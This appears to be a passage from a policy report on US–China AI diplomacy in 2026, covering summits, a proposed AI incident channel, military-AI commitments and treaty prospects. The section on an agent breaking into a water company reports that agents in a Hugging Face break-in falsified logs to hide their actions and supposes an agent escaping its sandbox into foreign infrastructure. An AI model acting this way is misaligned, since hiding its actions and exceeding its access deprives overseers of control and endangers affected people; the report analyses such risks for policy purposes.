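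The laboratory leaders who told Graylin in July that they felt no pressure may not have known about the plan. Graylin also suggests that officials may have disagreed about it, or that the limits were narrower than a general move to closed models.

Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting certain AI technologies from China, including open weights, according to Inc. Russia. The rule doesn't cover weights that were already public, such as K3's, or models that foreigners can use only online. Inc. Russia could not establish whether it would apply to K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised for 4 November. Registration is much milder than a ban, but it favours online access over downloads, and a government can cut off only online access.

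Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic* that China's generosity "was always temporary". If Beijing does hold back its best models, it could cite the same security worries that led Washington to restrict Anthropic. Withholding them might be good for safety, but Chatham House expects it to make Chinese AI less attractive abroad. Foreign users would keep the copies they have, but those become outdated quickly, as K3's fall in the rankings showed. Governments that had chosen Chinese AI to avoid depending on Washington would depend on Beijing for newer models.

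## Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have discussed the dangers of AI on and off since 2023, such as an AI agent from one country getting inside a power station in the other. They have agreed to set up an incident channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but by early December 2026 neither government appeared to have said who would answer it.

The table separates what both governments confirmed about AI at each leaders' meeting from what one of them announced alone.

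| Meeting | Both confirmed | Only the Americans announced | Only the Chinese announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | – | – | A government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, with an exchange due by or in November, and an incident channel | A shared decision to say "super intelligence" | "Respect" for the American choice of term |
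| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Talks on keeping AI under human control | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Xi's call for coordination against AI's safety risks |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi first discussed an emergency line for AI at their November 2023 meeting in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about the idea, and the two sides authorised talks. The talks opened in Geneva in May 2024 with a large American delegation. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

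China's choice of delegates may not have helped the talks. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Chinese foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania rather than its arms control department. Diplomats who manage relations with the United States could hardly ignore China's main complaint about American technology policy.

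Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima that November. According to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point, which China had never done before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Xi also attacked American chip export controls at the meeting, but this did not prevent an agreement on AI.

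The published wording of the Lima sentence covers only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Some accounts suggest it covers more. The Los Angeles Times, for example, describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would include the systems that detect missiles and pass on orders. Under the published wording, a military could still let AI scan radar data and rank the president's options.

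### Beijing, May 2026

Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks but found them uninterested. They changed their minds in the spring of 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos. On the Sunday before Trump flew to Beijing, a senior American official told reporters that Washington wanted a channel with China on AI, like those the two countries already had in other areas, though nobody had decided what form it would take.

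After the summit, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI as a formal outcome. The American government had not issued a matching statement when the Asia Society's analysts wrote about the dialogue, and they took this as a sign that Washington was not ready. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the leaders discussed the dialogue in May but did not formalise it. The dialogue therefore remained mostly a Chinese announcement for four months.

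### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 8 September, weeks before the next summit, three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also led with AI in its headline, but its summary described the exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

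The two countries agreed to the proposal during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describe the agreement in almost the same words. The two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November", while Xinhua wrote "in November".

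The two governments differed more over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, which China neither confirmed nor denied, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. When reporters asked, the foreign ministry replied that China respected the American choice of term (Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)). The ministry politely did not adopt the term, and Chinese statements have continued to use "AI".

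The disagreement could cause harm if the two names mean different things. Researchers use "superintelligence" in a narrower sense, and neither government has published a definition of an "SI incident". A written agreement on the channel should define the term, so that an official in a crisis can't claim that the agreement doesn't cover an ordinary rogue agent.

The two governments also described the spirit of the agreement differently. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the "fairness" both leaders had endorsed meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan quoted Trump as saying that the Chinese wanted to stop America's progress because America was far ahead, and that America would stay ahead. Sullivan had said that Chinese officials saw American safety proposals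 as a trap, and Trump seemed to view China's proposals the same way.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

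Trump and Xi met on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The account mentions no agreement about military decisions. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that, by China's account, the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for "strategic stability", without details or a timetable.

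The American announcements came a day later, when Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview and Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super", so he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". Trump did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). He had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails at all. His tone had changed, but no American or Chinese company had a new duty as a result.

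It is unclear whether the November exchange took place, as no report of a separate session of the dialogue seems to have appeared by early December. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had interpreted the promised exchange as the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments met their deadline, but without the specialists who would have to compare testing methods. The leaders have another chance to talk in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. Both confirmed in September that they would meet there, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

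### What the incident channel would need

Bessent has said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The governments first have to decide what counts as an AI incident. Three specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave different answers. Paul Triolo suggested cases where an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings would count serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that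 use AI.

These definitions would produce very different channels. Officials might exchange messages often under Triolo's definition, because agents can enter systems without damaging them. They would talk rarely under Chan's, perhaps only after people had been hurt. Neither channel would work well for deliberate attacks, because a government won't report an attack it ordered, though it might well report one by a criminal who had used a domestic model. A sensible compromise would be a low threshold for routine messages between technicians and a high one for alerting ministers.

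That compromise also affects who should staff the channel. Triolo thinks it needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes. CAISI and the members of CnAISDA could understand an agent's logs, but neither body can order a company to switch anything off. Sisson wants incidents that touch nuclear command systems to reach the two leaders quickly. Technicians could therefore handle the evidence and pass the most serious cases to officials with the authority to act. The two governments would exchange those officials' names beforehand.

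Earlier hotlines between the two countries have not always worked. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A hotline does not help if the official receiving the call has no permission to answer. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test calls and exchanges about minor incidents would show whether officials on the other side respond.

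Governments also need companies to tell them about incidents, because the companies own the models and see the logs. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents at home. US federal law has no such requirement. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, notes that the private sector has no part in the proposed system.

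### An agent breaks into a water company

Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing its agents' hacking skills on a sealed practice network. Without being told to, one agent finds a way out, picks up a leaked password and enters the control system of a water company in Chengdu. Much of this hypothetical case has already happened. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved nearly 700 agents that were built with OpenAI models and were taking part in a safety exercise. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

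The warning would have to pass through five stages, and it could fail at any of them.

1. *The company notices.* The agents that entered Hugging Face falsified logs to hide what they had done. If the San Francisco agent does the same, the Chinese water company may discover the break-in first.
2. *The company tells the American government.* California's law gives it up to 15 days to report a critical incident, and then only to the state. Its lawyers may advise it to find out more before calling Washington.
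3. *American officials decide whether to send an alert.* Someone has to judge whether entering a control system without changing anything is serious enough, and has to have the authority to admit that an American product did it.
4. *The alert goes to Beijing.* To be useful, it should include the time of the break-in, the internet addresses the agent used, the systems it reached, and whether the company has stopped it.
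5. *Chinese officials check the alert.* The water company compares the details with its own records, closes the hole and looks for anything the agent left behind.

Chinese officials then have to decide whether to believe that the intrusion was an accident, which a spy caught in the same system would also claim. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

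Technical evidence would do more than a bare denial to persuade Chinese officials that an incident was an accident, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the officials initially think an attack is three times as likely as an accident, which puts the chance of an accident at 25 percent. If an honest government and a lying one are equally likely to send a bare denial, it doesn't change that estimate. Now suppose the Americans send full technical details and proof that the agent has stopped. An honest government might do this 60 percent of the time, and an attacker only 10 percent of the time. Because this evidence is six times as likely after an accident, it raises the odds of an accident from 1:3 to 6:3, or a chance of about 67 percent.

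A warning that arrives before China has noticed anything is even more convincing, because an attacker would almost never reveal a successful break-in. If an honest government would send one this early 40 percent of the time and an attacker 2 percent of the time, the odds become 20 to 3 in favour of an accident, or about 87 percent. A slow warning looks much more like an excuse, so the 15-day reporting deadline in California's law matters to diplomacy as well as to safety.

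Who makes the call also matters. The NSA has some of the best technical staff in the American government, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so Chinese officials would have reason to doubt its word. A civilian agency might persuade them more easily if it had the same facts.

Both sides would also give away secrets by using the channel. The American company would have to explain how its agent got in, which would teach the Chinese side a hacking method, and China would confirm in its reply which parts of a water system an intruder could reach. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the governments protect such information. They could start by agreeing not to publish it or use it for intelligence, although neither could be sure that the other had complied.

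The channel would work worst for open-weight models. If someone in a third country downloads Kimi K3 and loses control of an agent built on it, Moonshot has no logs and the Chinese government has nothing to report. A warning system in which each country reports on its own models would miss this case. The two governments would also need to use the channel for questions, so that the affected one could ask whether the other knew anything.

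### Humans and military decisions

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on CNBC on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carries a Reuters account of the interview, in which he gave the commitment three forms:

- humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
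- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of which way to turn. The second covers only major actions, but from start to finish. The third is the narrowest, because a person could approve the launch and leave AI to pick the targets for the next week. Negotiators would normally settle on one of these. The meaning of "major" is also unclear. It certainly includes a missile attack on a city, but it may or may not include a cyberattack on a port or a swarm of drones striking one radar station.

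"Involved" is also weaker than the Lima statement's phrase, "human control". An officer with ten seconds to accept a computer's recommendation is involved but may have little control. But the Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons, while the new understanding would also apply to conventional war, where armies are more likely to let AI act quickly.

Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the White House had not answered a request for comment by publication. Xi's public remark about keeping AI under human control is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it, since Chinese officials have used similar words about civilian AI for years. Until the Chinese government describes the understanding itself, it is best regarded as an American report of a conversation.

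According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard even if the agreement were precisely worded. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly remove the approval step. Each country's inspectors would need to read the code in the other's weapons, which no army is likely to allow.

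Each military could offer weaker checks by publishing its rules on who must approve what, briefing the other on how its officers train with AI, and keeping records that it could show after an accident. According to the Chinese list of outcomes, the two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could include a procedure for asking whether a person had ordered an attack.

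The administration has sent mixed signals about how much human control it wants over military AI. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic, partly over the company's limits on autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human accountability and judgement in military AI, but Congress has not passed them. Such a law would reassure Beijing more than a television interview, because Chinese officials could examine its terms.

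The understanding may still have some value without verification. No government wants software to start a war by mistake, so each side has a reason to keep to it whatever the other does. That reason is weakest when speed decides a battle and a commander fears that waiting for a human to decide will mean losing.

### AI safety in parallel

In July, Sheehan proposed an approach to the talks that he calls "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He argues that each country should make its own AI safer for its own security, and use the talks to get better at doing so. The two countries would share warnings about new threats and methods of testing AI for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading human control.

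Sharing tests is risky because knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it. Sheehan's rule is to share techniques that add much more safety than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to use a method that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. When a technique is too risky to share, the experts could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

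The Americans can learn from talks without believing Chinese promises. If a Chinese official says that China takes a risk "very seriously", an American expert can ask how its laboratories test for it. The answers usually show whether anyone has thought hard about the problem. Sheehan concedes that such answers don't prove that anyone will act, but thinks they are useful evidence when officials combine them with an analysis of China's interests.

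The main objection is that knowing more may not slow anyone down. If American experts learn that Chinese laboratories skip a costly test, American companies may demand to skip it too. Harjani expects the competition itself to change little, since companies on both sides will keep looking for an advantage. Sheehan replies that leaders who lack information already assume the worst about the other side, so bad news from the talks only confirms what they believe, while good news can correct it. He accepts that his approach may not be enough if the technology moves quickly, and he treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

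Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, gave a less friendly reason to talk. She said the dialogue would let Washington see where Chinese AI was succeeding and failing, and help it understand vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument may win over American sceptics, but it also gives Chinese delegates good reason to reveal as little as possible.

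### What scientists can do unofficially

For less sensitive subjects, Sheehan would also use "Track II" dialogues, in which academics and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. The best-known series on extreme risks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At its March 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists, among them Andrew Yao, proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

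Participants in unofficial talks can't commit their governments to anything, which makes it easier to speak frankly but limits what they can achieve. In unofficial nuclear talks in 2024, while formal talks were stalled, Chinese academics told American scholars and retired officials that China's nuclear policy had not changed. This kept some information moving between the two countries but did not restart the formal talks. Scientists can similarly agree on what counts as a dangerous AI capability, which leaves their governments less to argue about later, but they can't tell Washington that a Chinese model has escaped unless its developer has told them.

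### Whether weak agencies will stall the talks

The Asia Society analysts agree that mistrust is a problem but point to a more practical one, which is that in both countries the people who can test frontier models are not the people with authority. A serious dialogue needs technical knowledge, national security powers, an understanding of industry, diplomats and access to the top leaders, and no agency in either capital has all five.

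Bessent leads the American side because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations he already ran. Trump trusts him, but the Treasury has little experience with AI and his staff is small. CAISI knows the models best, but its reports on Chinese AI make it an awkward partner for Chinese officials. The analysts say the Geneva channel failed mainly because it relied on general diplomats and White House staff who lacked technical capacity and had no power over frontier models.

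The four attendees' account of Geneva suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the Chinese delegation wanted to talk about chips. Better engineers would not have changed its instructions. The Lima statement supports this objection, because two leaders agreed on it without any capable AI agency behind them. The analysts can reply that the statement was a single sentence and needed no staff, whereas an incident channel needs people on duty every night, however well the two presidents get on. This reply is persuasive for the channel but less so for statements of principle.

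The analysts expect progress to take at least one to two years and suggest starting with risks that both governments already recognise. One possibility is the risk that AI could help terrorists obtain nuclear or biological weapons, which neither government wants third parties to have. The American nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. At least one American body therefore has expertise and official standing, but no Chinese counterpart has been named.

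### Whether China wants chips in return

Many American officials suspect that China talks about safety to get better chips. They can cite the Geneva meeting and Xi's complaints in Lima. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese academic quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, thinks the Communist Party's aim in this year's summits was simply to keep talking and drag things out.

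Events since September only partly support them. China agreed to the incident channel without any public concession on chips, and the new rule on rented chips did not stop Xi from meeting Trump in Shenzhen. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they can already buy, which suggests that Beijing is not desperate for that chip, though it might want a better one. A suspicious official could answer that China loses nothing by leaving the channel unfinished, and that doing so keeps the talks going until Washington is ready to make concessions.

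A trade would have some logic, because the United States has chips that China lacks, and China could offer limits on releasing dangerous models, which the United States can't impose. Sheehan opposes the idea and would walk away if the Chinese wanted only chips. He thinks AI safety is too complicated to do well as a half-hearted favour to another country. The deal would also be unbalanced, because China would keep the chips if it broke its promises. Washington could reduce that risk by renting out computing power in instalments and cutting it off after a breach, but it would still need a way to detect one.

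Because Bessent and He also negotiate tariffs, keeping AI safety separate from trade will be difficult. Chinese officials who raise chips can say that they are discussing trade with the trade negotiator. A separate meeting of technical experts would at least let the two sides discuss safety without anyone present who could grant chip export licences.

### Calls for binding limits

Some people think parallel efforts and a hotline are far too little. As long as both governments think they are in a race, each may cut safety work to keep up. A binding limit on the most dangerous kinds of development would let both slow down without either falling behind. Amodei's call to cooperate with China on the pace of AI and Guterres's call for a global framework are both consistent with this idea.

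Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, says part of the reason is that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore doesn't want to give up its advantage, and China doesn't want to make its disadvantage permanent. McGuire thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that current relations allow. When asked about the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" in the AI race.

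Supporters of a treaty can reasonably argue that compliance could be verified, at least for the largest projects. A big training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than code. A limit on such runs would be easier to check than a promise about military software, but it would need constant revision because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

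They have a harder time showing why either leader would sign. Their best evidence is how fast opinions have changed. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre in Washington, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Six months later, Trump was promising joint guardrails. One alarming model was enough to reopen the talks. A serious accident might do more, but a treaty drafted afterwards would come too late to prevent that accident.
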